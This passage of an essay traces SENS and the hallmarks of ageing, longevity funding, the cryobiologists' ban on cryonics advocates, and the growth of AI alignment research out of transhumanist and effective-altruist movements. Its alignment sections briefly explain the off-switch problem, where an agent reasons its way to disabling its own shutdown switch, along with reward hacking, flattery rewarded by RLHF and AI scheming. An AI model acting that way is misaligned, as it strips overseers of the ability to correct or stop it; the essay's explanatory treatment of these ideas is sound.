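In July 2005, four months before the exchange, *MIT Technology Review*, whose editors were sceptical of de Grey, had helped offer $20,000 to any biologist who could show that SENS was unworthy of learned debate. In 2006 the judges decided nobody had done so, but they did not find SENS convincing either and described it as a set of untested ideas. Warner published a calmer critique that year. De Grey applauded its tone but rejected its conclusion in *SENS is hard, yes, but not too hard to try* (de Grey, 2006).

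### SENS and the hallmarks of ageing

In 2013 Carlos López-Otín and four other biologists published "The hallmarks of aging" in the journal *Cell*, and it became the field's standard framework. They listed nine processes:

1. Genomic instability, or damage to DNA.
2. Telomere attrition, the shortening of chromosome ends.
3. Epigenetic alterations, changes in which genes a cell uses.
4. Loss of proteostasis, the upkeep of the cell's proteins.
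5. Deregulated nutrient sensing.
6. Mitochondrial dysfunction.
7. Cellular senescence.
8. Stem cell exhaustion.
9. Altered communication between cells.

In 2023, "Hallmarks of Aging: An Expanding Universe" added three more hallmarks: failures of autophagy (the process by which cells recycle their own parts), chronic inflammation, and changes in the microbes that live in the body.

To qualify as a hallmark of ageing, a process had to appear in normal ageing, speed ageing up when an experiment made it worse, and slow ageing down when an experiment improved it. De Grey required only that a kind of damage built up and could plausibly do harm, and he thought that arguments about the definition of ageing just delayed treatments.

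The two lists overlap. Both include senescent cells, failing mitochondria, DNA damage and the loss of stem cells, and cellular waste is close to the fourth hallmark. De Grey has argued that the categories match well, and *Why SENS makes sense*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also calls them very similar. Some of his supporters take this as proof that the scientists who rejected SENS in 2005 adopted it eight years later without saying so.

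The overlap alone does not show that. De Grey compiled his list from decades of published biology, and López-Otín's group reviewed much of the same work, so similar lists were to be expected. Leonard Hayflick, for example, had shown in 1961 that human cells divide only a limited number of times, and biologists had suspected since the 1970s that mitochondria play a role in ageing.

The differences between the lists are more informative. Nutrient sensing was one of the best-supported hallmarks, because many of the mutations that lengthen the lives of worms and mice affect it. De Grey left it off his list because it is part of the ordinary chemistry he wanted to leave alone. He included the protein cross-links that stiffen tissue, which have no close counterpart among the nine hallmarks. Each list looks the way it would have without the other. Showing influence would require citations, letters,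 or an idea that began with de Grey and later appeared in laboratory work.

Killing senescent cells is the best candidate for an idea that the field took from de Grey. He proposed it in 2002, and in 2011 researchers at the Mayo Clinic did it in mice bred to age fast, which delayed several of the animals' disorders. This was a success for one part of SENS. But Campisi, de Grey's co-author, was already a leading authority on these cells, so he may have learned more from her field than he contributed to it.

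García-Barranquero and Pérez-González (2025), in *SENS vs. the hallmarks of aging*, find that the two frameworks still have different aims. De Grey regards ageing as a disease that people have a duty to defeat. López-Otín's group describes ageing as a natural process and hopes to improve health during it. Public bodies such as the National Institutes of Health mainly support work on the hallmarks, whereas SENS has relied on technology investors and crowdfunding among transhumanists.

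De Grey's attitude has gained more acceptance than his list. Around the time of the 2013 paper, many biogerontologists began to call their work *geroscience*, which aims to prevent many diseases at once by treating the ageing that underlies them. Gems, Okholm and Lemoine (2024), in *Inflated expectations*, describe it as "a practical, engineering-type strategy", whose followers think that a list of mechanisms is enough to start testing treatments and that the causes of ageing are too complex to explain. Warner's group had mocked a similar approach in 2005. Gems and his colleagues think the change was a mistake, and they do not mention de Grey. They attribute it instead to the National Institutes of Health and its networks, and to the failure of older theories of ageing.

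### Years of life and years of health

Scientists in the field now usually say they want to lengthen *healthspan*, the years a person spends in good health. The leaders of the Buck Institute, a Californian research centre on ageing, told proto.life that they were not going to make anyone immortal and wouldn't necessarily want to.

The aim of adding healthy years is much older than de Grey. The first issue of the *Journal of Gerontology*, in 1946, had the motto "to add life to years, not just years to life" on its cover. Scientists' return to this aim need not have been a retreat forced on them by de Grey's notoriety. They had good reasons to return to it, because politicians worry about the cost of an ageing population and few voters oppose better health.

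*Longevity Dividend*, a text from a campaign that began in 2006, makes this case in terms of health and wealth. The campaign's founders, who included Miller and the NIA's first director, Robert Butler, wanted to delay ageing by about seven years. They chose seven because an adult's risk of dying doubles roughly every seven years. After such a delay, a 70-year-old would have the risk that a 63-year-old has today, so the risk at every age would fall by about half.

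People with half the risk of dying also live longer, so the campaign was in effect a plan to extend life by about seven years, presented as a plan for health. Promising health without longevity generally runs into this difficulty. *Tragedy and delight* distinguishes *compressed morbidity*, in which people are ill for a shorter time but die at about the same age, from slowing ageing and from stopping it. Scientists have delayed illness in laboratory animals by slowing ageing, but they have not compressed morbidity without also lengthening life. De Grey made the same point in 2005, calling compression by this route a pipe dream.

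David Gems, who co-wrote the attack on geroscience, agrees with de Grey about this. In *Against "Extending Healthspan but Not Lifespan" as a Goal for Biogerontology*, Gems, Iijima and de Magalhães object to the slogan because it disowns longer life, a likely result of success. Many treatments that prevent illness also save lives, and doctors do not normally treat that as a drawback. The field's more ambitious goals have become unfashionable, but not because anyone showed that healthspan could be extended without extending lifespan.

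The change of language did lead to a plan for a trial. In October 2013 biologists met at Erice in Sicily to choose treatments that might slow ageing in people. *Interventions to Slow Aging in Humans* records their shortlist, which included diets that imitate fasting and drugs that activate AMPK, an enzyme that responds when a cell is low on energy. Metformin, a cheap, long-established diabetes drug, activates AMPK. Nir Barzilai of the Albert Einstein College of Medicine in New York and his colleagues then designed a trial called TAME (Targeting Aging with Metformin).

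In the TAME (Targeting Aging with Metformin) trial, researchers planned to give metformin or a placebo to about 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 without diabetes and follow them for about six years. The US Food and Drug Administration approves drugs for diseases and does not classify ageing as a disease, so the trial would measure how long people went before they had a heart attack, a stroke, cancer, dementia or another serious condition, or died. Slower ageing would be a reasonable explanation if metformin delayed several unrelated diseases, but not if it delayed only heart attacks.

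Researchers first discussed a trial of metformin for ageing with the US Food and Drug Administration in 2015, and a decade later they were still looking for the money to run it. The patents on metformin ran out long ago, so no company would profit much from a good result. The case for the drug has also weakened. A 2014 study of British medical records suggested that diabetics who took metformin outlived people without diabetes, but a 2022 study of Danish records did not, and metformin alone did not significantly lengthen life in a large American programme of mouse experiments.

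Rapamycin, which doctors use to prevent the rejection of transplanted organs, has much better evidence in mice. It makes them live longer even when treatment starts late in life. David Barzilai (2026) calls this result a landmark, and cites trials in which short courses of related drugs improved older people's response to influenza vaccine. But nobody has shown that rapamycin makes people live longer. Barzilai nevertheless wants geroscientists to state openly that they aim for longer life, provided that strength and independence last longer too.

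### Billionaires and the return of rejuvenation

While TAME lacked funding, investors were backing longevity companies. Researchers had estimated that the trial would cost tens of millions of dollars. Investors have put about $2.5 billion into Calico, a company started by Google's founders, and in 2022 Altos Labs raised $3 billion to work on rejuvenating cells. Either sum would have paid for TAME dozens of times over, but a company needs something it can sell, and TAME did not offer that.

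Private donors changed what scientists could say. Nautilus' *The Immortality Hype* reports that insiders regard the donors' money as "a culturally disruptive force", which helped to shift research from the diseases of old age to ageing itself. Cryptocurrency investors gave to de Grey's cause. In 2005, Warner's group had considered talk of rejuvenation unworthy of respect, but in November 2023 the XPRIZE Foundation announced a $101 million prize for a treatment that makes people's muscles, minds and immune systems at least ten years younger.

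Much of the prize money came from Hevolution, a foundation created by royal decree in Saudi Arabia. Gems and colleagues reported that it would provide around $1 billion a year. In early 2025 its chief executive, Mehmood Khan, put its total funding at over $400 million in two years, according to *Impressions from Hevolution's Global Healthspan Summit 2025* (2025). That is about a fifth of the promised rate, though enough to support more than 200 laboratories. Khan called Hevolution the second-largest funder of geroscience in the world.

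Gems, who attended the 2023 meeting in Riyadh where Hevolution announced the prize, suspects a bubble. In *Inflated expectations* he and his co-authors list disappointments in the field since the 1990s. Eating less did not have the same effect in rhesus monkeys as in rodents. Defects in growth hormone lengthen life in mice but not in people. GlaxoSmithKline lost $720 million on resveratrol, a compound found in red wine. They argue that investors have not noticed such results, and that scientists who need investors have little reason to point them out. They compare the present unfavourably with 1997, when two Cambridge chemists worked out the principle of a new way to read DNA, then spent ten years turning it into machines. Nobody in Riyadh could name a similar discovery that made this the right time to treat ageing.

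The enthusiasts' forecasts have not held up well either. Fight Aging!'s *A Gameplan to End Age-Related Disease* (2014) predicted that de Grey's methods could produce rejuvenated mice in a decade with funding of $100 million a year. The SENS Research Foundation then had about $5 million a year, so the prediction was never tested. But companies have since spent far more than $100 million a year on ageing, mostly on other methods, and have not stopped mice from growing old. De Grey also suggested in 2005 that people might beat ageing within 25 years, a period that ends in 2030.

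By 2026 the campaigners and the scientists had partly adopted each other's vocabulary. The Alliance for Longevity Initiatives, an American lobby for longer life, argued for a new federal institute in its *Call for a New National Institute for Healthy Longevity and Aging Research* (2025), mostly citing Medicare costs and labour shortages. Florence Mahoney could have made many of the same arguments. The entrepreneur Bryan Johnson is less discreet and has gathered a large following under the slogan "Don't Die".

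Scientists have meanwhile started to avoid the words they once used to sound respectable. On 7 May 2026 the Academy for Health and Lifespan Research renamed itself the Academy of Geroscience because, according to BriefGlance's *Academy Rebrands to Champion Geroscience, Combat Aging Hype* (2026), people often use "longevity" and "healthspan" without a firm scientific basis. "Healthspan" had been the sober alternative to "immortality", but scientists now need another term because businesses adopted it when it sold well.

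### The cryobiologists' by-law

Biogerontologists argued with de Grey in their journals, and some attended his conferences. Cryobiologists, who study the effects of cold on living things, opposed cryonics enthusiasts much more strongly.

*Cryonics* is the freezing of people after legal death in the hope that later medicine will revive them. Robert Ettinger, a physics teacher, proposed it in 1962. *Failed Futures, Broken Promises, and the Prospect of Cybernetic Immortality* (Shoffstall, 2016) connects the origins of cryonics with cybernetics and with NASA's research on adapting the human body to space. The early societies were amateur and short of money, and the one in New York collapsed in 1974. In 1979, nine abandoned bodies turned up in a cemetery vault in Chatsworth, California, where the local society had let them thaw and decompose.

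Cryobiologists were working on storing blood, sperm, embryos and organs, and they needed hospitals to trust them. In 1982 the Society for Cryobiology adopted a by-law that allowed its governors, by a two-thirds vote, to refuse or expel anyone whose conduct they judged harmful to the society. Such conduct specifically included practicing or promoting "freezing deceased persons in anticipation of their reanimation". Mike Darwin, a cryonicist, printed the text in *Cold War* (1991), a hostile history of the quarrel between cryobiologists and cryonicists.

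The Ecological Society of America had only restricted what a committee could do, whereas under the cryobiologists' rule a member could lose membership for promoting an idea. The cryobiologists had reason to fear scandal after Chatsworth, but a rule against fraud or neglect would have dealt with that case. Their rule also applied to careful people who told customers honestly that revival was unlikely.

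The rule made it risky for a young cryobiologist to be open about an interest in cryonics. It is hard to say how many people it put off, since those who never apply leave no record. It did not keep out Gregory Fahy, who had been interested in cryonics since his youth. He published the case for *vitrification* of organs in the society's journal in 1984, and the society later made him a fellow.

Ordinary freezing damages organs because ice crystals tear the tissue and the remaining liquid water becomes salty enough to poison the cells. In vitrification, researchers replace much of the water with protective chemicals and cool the organ until it sets like glass, without crystals. These chemicals are toxic at high concentrations. Warming is also difficult because an organ that warms unevenly can crack, and ice can form in the parts that warm slowly.

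Fahy's company, 21st Century Medicine, got much of its money from supporters of life extension. His team vitrified a rabbit's kidney, warmed it and transplanted it into a rabbit, which lived for 48 days with no other kidney. Alcor adopted the company's solution to preserve its own customers. So the by-law separated two groups, but money and methods still passed between them, and at least one useful line of research depended on the donors the society most wanted to avoid.

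The next large advance came from the University of Minnesota, where researchers reported in 2023 that they had vitrified rat kidneys and stored them for up to 100 days. To warm the kidneys evenly, they filled the blood vessels with iron oxide nanoparticles and heated the particles with a magnetic field. Rats with no other kidneys survived on the transplants. A human kidney weighs about a hundred times as much as a rat's, which makes it harder to cool and warm without cracking it or letting ice form.

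None of this shows whether anyone could revive a frozen person. The kidneys came from healthy animals, and the researchers protected them before any damage occurred, whereas a cryonics patient has already died of something. The Society for Cryobiology has since softened its tone. In its position statement, it respects people's freedom to make such arrangements but calls the storage of the dead "an act of speculation or hope, not science".

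## Alignment research and the movements it came from

Cryobiologists adopted a by-law that let their society expel cryonics enthusiasts. Alignment researchers have no society that could adopt such a rule, but since about 2016 their field has grown away from the movements that started it, mostly because people and organisations outside those movements began to do and fund the work.

### Two transhumanist institutes

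The Foresight Institute's blog announced "Coding a Transhuman AI" in its first post in 2000. The paper was by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American aged twenty, who that year co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025), in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, call it a transhumanist organisation that set out to prepare for a technological *singularity*, the point at which machines become smarter than people and change the world beyond prediction. Yudkowsky at first hoped to bring the singularity about quickly, but by 2005 he feared that such a machine would destroy humanity, and the institute turned to preventing that. According to Kleske (2026), in *Rationalists*, he had meanwhile started a mailing list about superintelligence called SL4, short for "Shock Level 4".

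The philosopher Nick Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. In a 2003 paper, he imagined a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns the Earth into paperclips because nothing in that goal gives it a reason to stop. He opened the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005.

Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* notes that Norbert Wiener raised this worry before the transhumanists did, in a 1960 essay that also warned of "the dominance of the machine". But transhumanists expected machines to become far more intelligent than people, perhaps within their own lifetimes, and some were willing to make a career of working on the danger when no university department would have hired them to do it.

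### LessWrong as school and journal

Rao (2026) recalls in *EA Safety* that the rationalist community grew out of *Overcoming Bias*, a blog that began around 2006. Yudkowsky wrote for it almost daily, partly to teach readers the habits of thought he believed they needed before they could judge his arguments about AI. In 2009 he moved his essays to a new site, LessWrong. He also wrote a very long Harry Potter fan fiction about scientific reasoning, and many prominent alignment researchers say his writing helped bring them into the field, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*.

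LessWrong gave the young field a place to publish. Alignment researchers still post results there and on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, where they can get detailed comments within days. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world".

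Publishing on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum had drawbacks. LessWrong also carries posts about transhumanism and what Transformer calls techno-eugenics, and people who work on alignment professionally can't join the Alignment Forum until its existing members trust them. David Krueger, a professor of AI at the University of Montreal, said that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of neural networks at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion.

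### Open Philanthropy changes its mind

Effective altruists supplied most of the money for alignment research, though they were reluctant at first. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained why he would not recommend a grant to MIRI. He agreed with many of its most controversial views, but few people with relevant expertise in AI endorsed its work. He also thought a group with the rare insight MIRI claimed should have been able to turn it into impressive achievements or affiliations.

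Karnofsky went on to lead Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2015 it reversed the decision. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had come out the year before, and many established AI researchers had signed an open letter calling for work on the subject. In 2011 Karnofsky had counted the experts' silence against MIRI, which had not changed much since. In 2015 he concluded that "there simply is no mainstream academic or other field" with the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the problem than Bostrom and MIRI's staff.

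Open Philanthropy's yearly spending on technical safety rose from about $1.2 million in 2015 to $81.7 million in 2021. The rise was uneven, and $30 million of the $43 million spent in 2017 was a single grant to OpenAI, then a non-profit.

Few others would fund alignment research. A computer science professor told Taillandier and colleagues that he might work on AI safety "if I were a better person", but that he would lose his funding and could no longer support as many students. People who enter the field for philosophical reasons join the movement first. A graduate student in the same study had doubted the technical arguments but was won over by population ethics, the branch of philosophy concerned with how much the welfare of future people matters.

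### Five problems and a cleaning robot

In June 2016 six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". They argued that one could discuss accidents productively without invoking superintelligence, which tended to make the discussion speculative. Their main example was a robot that cleans offices:

1. *Negative side effects.* The robot knocks over a vase because that is the fastest way across the room.
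2. *Reward hacking.* Its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it closes its eyes.
3. *Scalable oversight.* Its owner can't check every action, so it has to learn from occasional feedback.
4. *Safe exploration.* It should experiment with mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
5. *Distributional shift.* What it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

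Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, treat *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as the point at which philosophical worries became a technical agenda. They trace the problem of side effects to Bostrom's paperclip scenario, of which it is a small-scale version, and scalable oversight to the difficulty of supervising something more intelligent than oneself. The vocabulary had changed more than the worries, much as Frank Malina and Theodore von Kármán had kept building rockets but called the work "jet propulsion".

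However, the new vocabulary changed who could take part. A machine-learning student could train a program in a simulated room, measure how many vases it broke, and submit the result to a conference without holding any view about the singularity. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, two of the paper's six authors, later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. A third author, Paul Christiano, founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center and later became head of safety at the US government's AI institute.

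### Agent foundations and its decline

MIRI, by contrast, switched from public outreach to mathematical research in 2013 and began the work now called *agent foundations*, an attempt to understand an idealised intelligent agent before anyone builds a real one.

The off-switch problem is an example of this work. Suppose a machine gets a value of 1 for finishing its task and a value of *s* if people switch it off first, which they will do with probability *p*. Its expected value is (1 − *p*) + *ps* if it leaves the switch alone and 1 if it disables the switch. The difference, *p*(*s* − 1), is negative whenever *s* is less than 1, so the machine disables the switch. If *s* is greater than 1, the machine gets a higher value from being switched off and may misbehave to make people do it. If *s* is exactly 1, the machine is indifferent, so it has no reason to maintain the switch and will let it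 break if repairs would lower the machine's expected value at all. MIRI's researchers found no fully satisfactory solution.

They also asked how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not had time to prove. Their best-known answer, *logical induction* (2016), treats the probabilities as market prices and requires that no trader with a practical strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

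Results like these were attractive because they apply to any agent, whatever it is made of. But by about 2020 it was becoming clear that powerful AI would come from large neural networks, and nobody writes a value of *s* into a neural network. Its goals, if any, emerge from training, and researchers have to find out what they are. Donors increasingly preferred experiments on real models. In 2025 the groups that still specialised in agent foundations had perhaps eight full-time staff in total, out of roughly 600 people in technical safety. From 2019 to 2026 the three largest machine-learning conferences accepted 27 papers on agent foundations and 657 on *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a trained network.

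The off-switch problem remains unsolved in the general form MIRI posed. Researchers now mostly test whether particular models resist being shut down. These tests are more useful to someone about to release a model, but they don't show how the next model will behave.

### How a safety method became ordinary engineering

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) had nearly the opposite fate. Christiano, Jan Leike and others at OpenAI and DeepMind published the method in 2017 as a way to give a machine a goal that nobody can write down. It has three steps:

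1. The machine produces two attempts at a task, and a person picks the better one. This happens many times.
2. A second network, the *reward model*, learns to give each attempt a score that predicts people's choices. If attempts A and B score *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^(*b* − *a*)). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%.
3. The machine trains to produce attempts that the reward model scores highly.

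In one early demonstration, a simulated figure learned to do a backflip from about 900 such comparisons, although a good backflip is hard to define with a formula.

Companies needed language models to follow instructions, and the method turned out to work well for this. OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT. A keyword search of preprints finds 25 papers on RLHF and related methods in 2021, 275 in 2023 and 1,777 in 2025. Part of the rise comes from the broad search terms, which also cover later techniques that don't use a reward model. Even so, the method is now part of machine learning in general, and most people who use it would not call themselves alignment researchers.

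This was an awkward success for the field. A reward model learns what people approve of, and they may approve of a confident wrong answer or a flattering one. Researchers who think of RLHF as an attempt at Wiener's problem will look for such failures, while engineers who think of it as a way to make a product pleasant have less reason to look before customers complain.

### A genealogy of 323 events

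A genealogy of the field posted on LessWrong in 2026 is an attempt to measure these changes. It lists 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, such as the founding of an organisation, a grant or an important paper, and sorts them by year, who was responsible and kind of work. "Foundations and strategy", which includes agent foundations and Bostrom's kind of philosophy, fell from 67% of events in 2005–13 to 6% in 2024–26, while technical safety rose to about 60%. Researchers were responsible for 56% of the early events and 29% of the latest ones. Industry was responsible for 26% of the latest events and governments, which had been absent at the start, for 24%.

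The percentages look more precise than they are, because the list has only nine events for 2005–13. Six of those (67%) were in foundations and strategy, compared with about five (6%) of the 82 events, apart from grants, in the latest period. So the number of recorded events in foundations and strategy hardly changed, while the number in other categories grew.

The genealogy also warns that its counts reflect how the data were collected. Its compiler relied largely on retrospective accounts for the early years but searched original documents for the recent ones. Retrospective accounts mention only what still seemed important later, so a small policy announcement from 2025 is much more likely to be on the list than one from 2008. This bias inflates the growth in the total and may also exaggerate the role of governments, which publish everything they do. The direction of the change is still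 believable, because the conference papers, which come from a complete set of accepted papers, show a similar change.

The genealogy's itemised grants total $764 million, including about $415 million from philanthropic funds and about $339 million from governments. Almost all the government money dates from 2023 or later, and $233 million of it comes from the British government. Some of these sums are announced budgets that officials may not have spent, while the philanthropic total omits much of Open Philanthropy's giving. Governments have become major funders, but philanthropists have given more over the whole period.

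Neither total includes what AI companies spend on their own researchers. Interpretability is the largest subject at the conferences but received only about $1 million in itemised grants, presumably because companies and universities pay for most of it through salaries. Companies can withdraw support quickly. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power over four years to a team working on controlling superintelligent AI, but disbanded the team ten months later, after both its leaders left. Companies can also influence what gets published. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, legal and communications staff combed through papers for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start.

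### Bankruptcy, closure and new names

In 2022 the field briefly had a second very rich patron from effective altruism, Sam Bankman-Fried, who owned the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. A fund he set up gave at least $18.7 million to AI safety between February and August. Redwood Research, a non-profit in Berkeley, got $6.6 million from the fund and $10.7 million from Open Philanthropy that year. FTX went bankrupt in November, and some recipients had to return their grants. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

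The scandal badly damaged effective altruism's reputation and gave alignment researchers an obvious reason to keep their distance. The field still grew, with the three big conferences accepting 48 safety papers in 2022, 101 in 2023 and 370 in 2024. But OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month as the bankruptcy, and the public interest that followed would probably have outweighed any effect of the scandal, good or bad.

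Both of the original institutes left the field in 2024. The Future of Humanity Institute closed in April. According to its closing statement, Oxford's philosophy faculty had stopped it from raising funds or hiring since 2020 and then declined to renew its staff's contracts, so alignment researchers had no say in the closure. MIRI turned from technical research to communications and policy because its leaders no longer expected anyone to solve the technical problem in time. Like Victor Shelford's ecologists in 1946, they decided that the urgent work was political, but unlike the ecologists, they had not been told by others in their field to stop campaigning.

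The name changes of 2025 are weaker evidence. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both governments wanted to sound less worried about AI in general and more interested in national security or industry. The British institute's work also shifted towards studying whether models can carry out cyberattacks, but it runs a grant programme for alignment research too. MATS, a leading training programme for researchers, similarly changed what its initials stand for, from "ML Alignment & Theory Scholars" to "Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security".

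In November 2025 Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving and reorganised its work into 13 funds that other donors can join. This could eventually make the field less dependent on one fortune. It has not changed what the foundation supports, which still includes effective altruist conferences and student groups.

Effective altruists founded the career advice charity 80,000 Hours to help people choose careers that do the most good in any area. In 2025 it made advanced AI its explicit focus, according to Longterm Wiki's *80,000 Hours*, which also reports that 80% of the charity's funding comes from Coefficient Giving. As a movement devotes more of its effort to one field, the two become harder to separate, even if the field depends less on the movement.

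### Who does the work, and how they got there

By one count, about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025 and 500 on policy and related work, up from about 300 and 100 in 2022. The count covers organisations that say they work on AI safety, so it misses many academics. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI pointed out that it listed 10 people at the centre, where he would have counted 18.

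The conference papers suggest that the field has become much larger and less closely connected. In 2019 the conferences accepted nine papers about AI safety, or 0.3% of the total. In 2026, with one of the three conferences still to come, the figure was 999, or 8.3%. A language model identified the safety papers from their titles and abstracts. Five of the nine papers from 2019 had a connection to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 (16%) of the 954 papers from 2026 whose full text was available.

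That is the best evidence that the field has outgrown its movements, but it needs two qualifications. The list of known organisations is incomplete, so the true share is higher. Also, many of the papers are about *adversarial robustness*, or how to stop small malicious changes to an input from fooling a model. Computer scientists would have studied that without Yudkowsky's writing, so some of the apparent growth may come from older research that is now called safety.

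People who make a career of alignment research have often entered it through these movements. In 2023 Open Philanthropy surveyed 329 people who worked, or seemed likely to work, on catastrophic risks, and asked each for the four most important influences on their career. Asya's *The case for AI safety capacity building work* gives the results.

| Influence | Share who named it |
|---|---|
| University groups | 25% |
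| 80,000 Hours | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 11% |
| William MacAskill's writing | 5% |
| Bostrom's writing | 4% |
| LessWrong | 4% |
| MATS | 2% |

The philosopher MacAskill helped found effective altruism. Most of the entries in the table are the movement's own institutions, and 60% of respondents named at least one programme that Asya's team was funding. But the foundation ran the survey to evaluate its grants and chose people whose work it considered valuable, so it was likely to find people it already knew. The results also predate most of the field's growth.

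Asya's individual stories show how the route works. Someone handed Hobbhahn a copy of *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015. He took degrees in machine learning to prepare for safety work, got a grant from an effective altruist fund, paused his doctorate to join MATS, and then founded Apollo.

MATS now matters more than its place in the table suggests. It pairs newcomers with experienced researchers for a few months, and its mentors come from AI companies, the British government's institute and non-profits. Applications have risen about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer. MATS (2026) reports that about 2,200 people applied for summer 2026 and about 120 received offers. Most of those applicants can't have come from a few student societies, so the pool has probably become much more varied. Selection still favours people with connections, though. A reference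 from an AI safety organisation predicted success better than any other kind of reference.

In 2025, MATS also asked its former fellows what had helped them. Thirty-two mentioned better research skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional contacts and 21 a reference from their mentor. The MATS analysis concludes that fellows name skills less often than contacts and credentials, but this is true only if CVs, contacts and references are added together. The 123 people who answered were probably more successful than those who didn't.

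In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay looked at 647 former fellows of nine programmes like this and found that about 80% still worked in AI safety. Only 12.4% had done another fellowship beforehand, so most were not moving from one to the next. Clay judged who worked in AI safety by looking quickly through LinkedIn profiles, and people who left the field might not mention the fellowship there. The main gap in all these sources is that researchers were not asked directly whether they consider themselves effective altruists or rationalists.

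### Safety and ethics

AI ethics researchers study harm from existing systems, such as a hiring program that discriminates against women. Their field draws on law, critical theory and the social study of science, and has no roots in transhumanism. If alignment research were becoming an ordinary part of computer science, one might expect alignment and AI ethics researchers to work together more.

Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics, and classified the authors by the keywords in their papers. Among authors with more than one paper, 83.1% of coauthorships joined two people from the same field. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers alone and 68.2% for ethics researchers.

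The overall figure is higher than the figure for either field because a collaboration between fields counts once in the total but also once against each field. Out of 100 collaborations, about 47 join two safety researchers, 36 join two ethics researchers and 17 join one of each. This means 83 of the 100 stay within one field, compared with 47 of the 64 that involve a safety researcher and 36 of the 53 that involve an ethics researcher. If people had chosen partners without regard to field, about half of the collaborations would have stayed within one, so 83% is a real separation.

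The links that exist between the fields depend on a small number of people. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors from the network, the share of collaborations within one field rose to 90.7%.

However, the classification makes the gap between the fields look clearer than it is. Just over half of the authors with two or more papers had used keywords from both fields, and the three percentages are consistent only if the study excluded these people or assigned them to one field. Some of them may connect the fields, while others may have used a word like "fairness" only once.

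The movements partly explain the distance between AI safety and AI ethics researchers. Many ethics researchers object that speculation about human extinction takes money and attention from people whom AI is already harming, and safety researchers often find demands for justice too vague to build into a model. But many safety authors have no ties to effective altruism, and ethics researchers keep to themselves almost as much as safety researchers do. Demographers and geneticists ignored each other just as thoroughly after 1945.

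### The ties that remain

Alignment research has almost no ties left to transhumanism. The field's founding institutes have closed or moved on to other work, and a newcomer can do the technical work without having heard of the singularity. Rationalists no longer control the research agenda, but they still run the field's most important discussion site. The ties to effective altruism are the strongest, because they consist of money and people.

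Coefficient Giving's team for recruiting and training people, which now works mostly on AI, gave away over $150 million in 2025, Asya reports. That is about as much as the genealogy lists for the British government's AI institute over several years. Transformer, which itself gets most of its money from Coefficient, reports that the same small circle of donors supports training programmes, research groups and events. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, began as a project of Christiano's research centre and has hired people from Coefficient and 80,000 Hours. In Berkeley and San Francisco, researchers often live with, date and work alongside one another, and some of those relationships are between people at AI companies and people at the groups that check on them.

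Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues offer an account of how such a community holds together. They call it an *epistemic community*, a group with shared values and shared ways of deciding what is true. Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, lists the four places where they studied it:

- Career advice and online forums bring people in and teach them what to read.
- Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive tell them how urgent the work is.
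- Research papers turn the concern into technical problems.
- Prize competitions attract outsiders to questions that the community has chosen. In 2022, for example, the FTX fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change its mind about the risk from AI.

Ahmed and colleagues also argue that members who take jobs in companies, universities and government bring their ideas with them. If so, the growth of government and industry in the genealogy is poor evidence of separation. An official at the British institute counts there as "government", even if a student group brought her into the field and an effective altruist foundation paid for her training. This is a serious objection to reading much into the 24%, but it applies best to the few hundred people in specialised organisations, and much less to the hundreds of conference papers a year with no known link to the community.

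A shared belief may also outlast the institutions. In February 2026, 59 leading figures in AI safety and the study of existential risk estimated the chance that humanity would die out or permanently lose control of its future before 2100. Their median estimate was 25%. They were attending a summit on the subject, so they were not a random sample. But they set priorities and train newcomers, and their main worry is still the one that Yudkowsky and Bostrom started with. Unlike human genetics, the field has not scaled back its stated ambition, although most of its daily work is on smaller problems.

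Insularity can affect what researchers conclude. A paper described in Transformer compares studies of *scheming*, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals of its own, with attempts fifty years ago to teach apes language. The ape researchers badly wanted to see language and often saw it. The paper warns that a close-knit group which already expects AI to deceive people may likewise read too much into a model's behaviour. It still treats scheming as a serious risk and calls for stricter experiments. Peer review by strangers would help, but Krueger has found that researchers outside universities often see no need for it. One reason they give is that everyone they want to talk to already works with them.

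Outsiders often treat the field and the movement as one thing. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reports that the Trump administration has attacked effective altruism for promoting AI "doom". Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, complains that the movement has grown too close to AI companies. A graduate student working on interpretability may find either criticism applied to her work, even if she has never been to an effective altruism meeting.

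## What the cases have in common and where they differ

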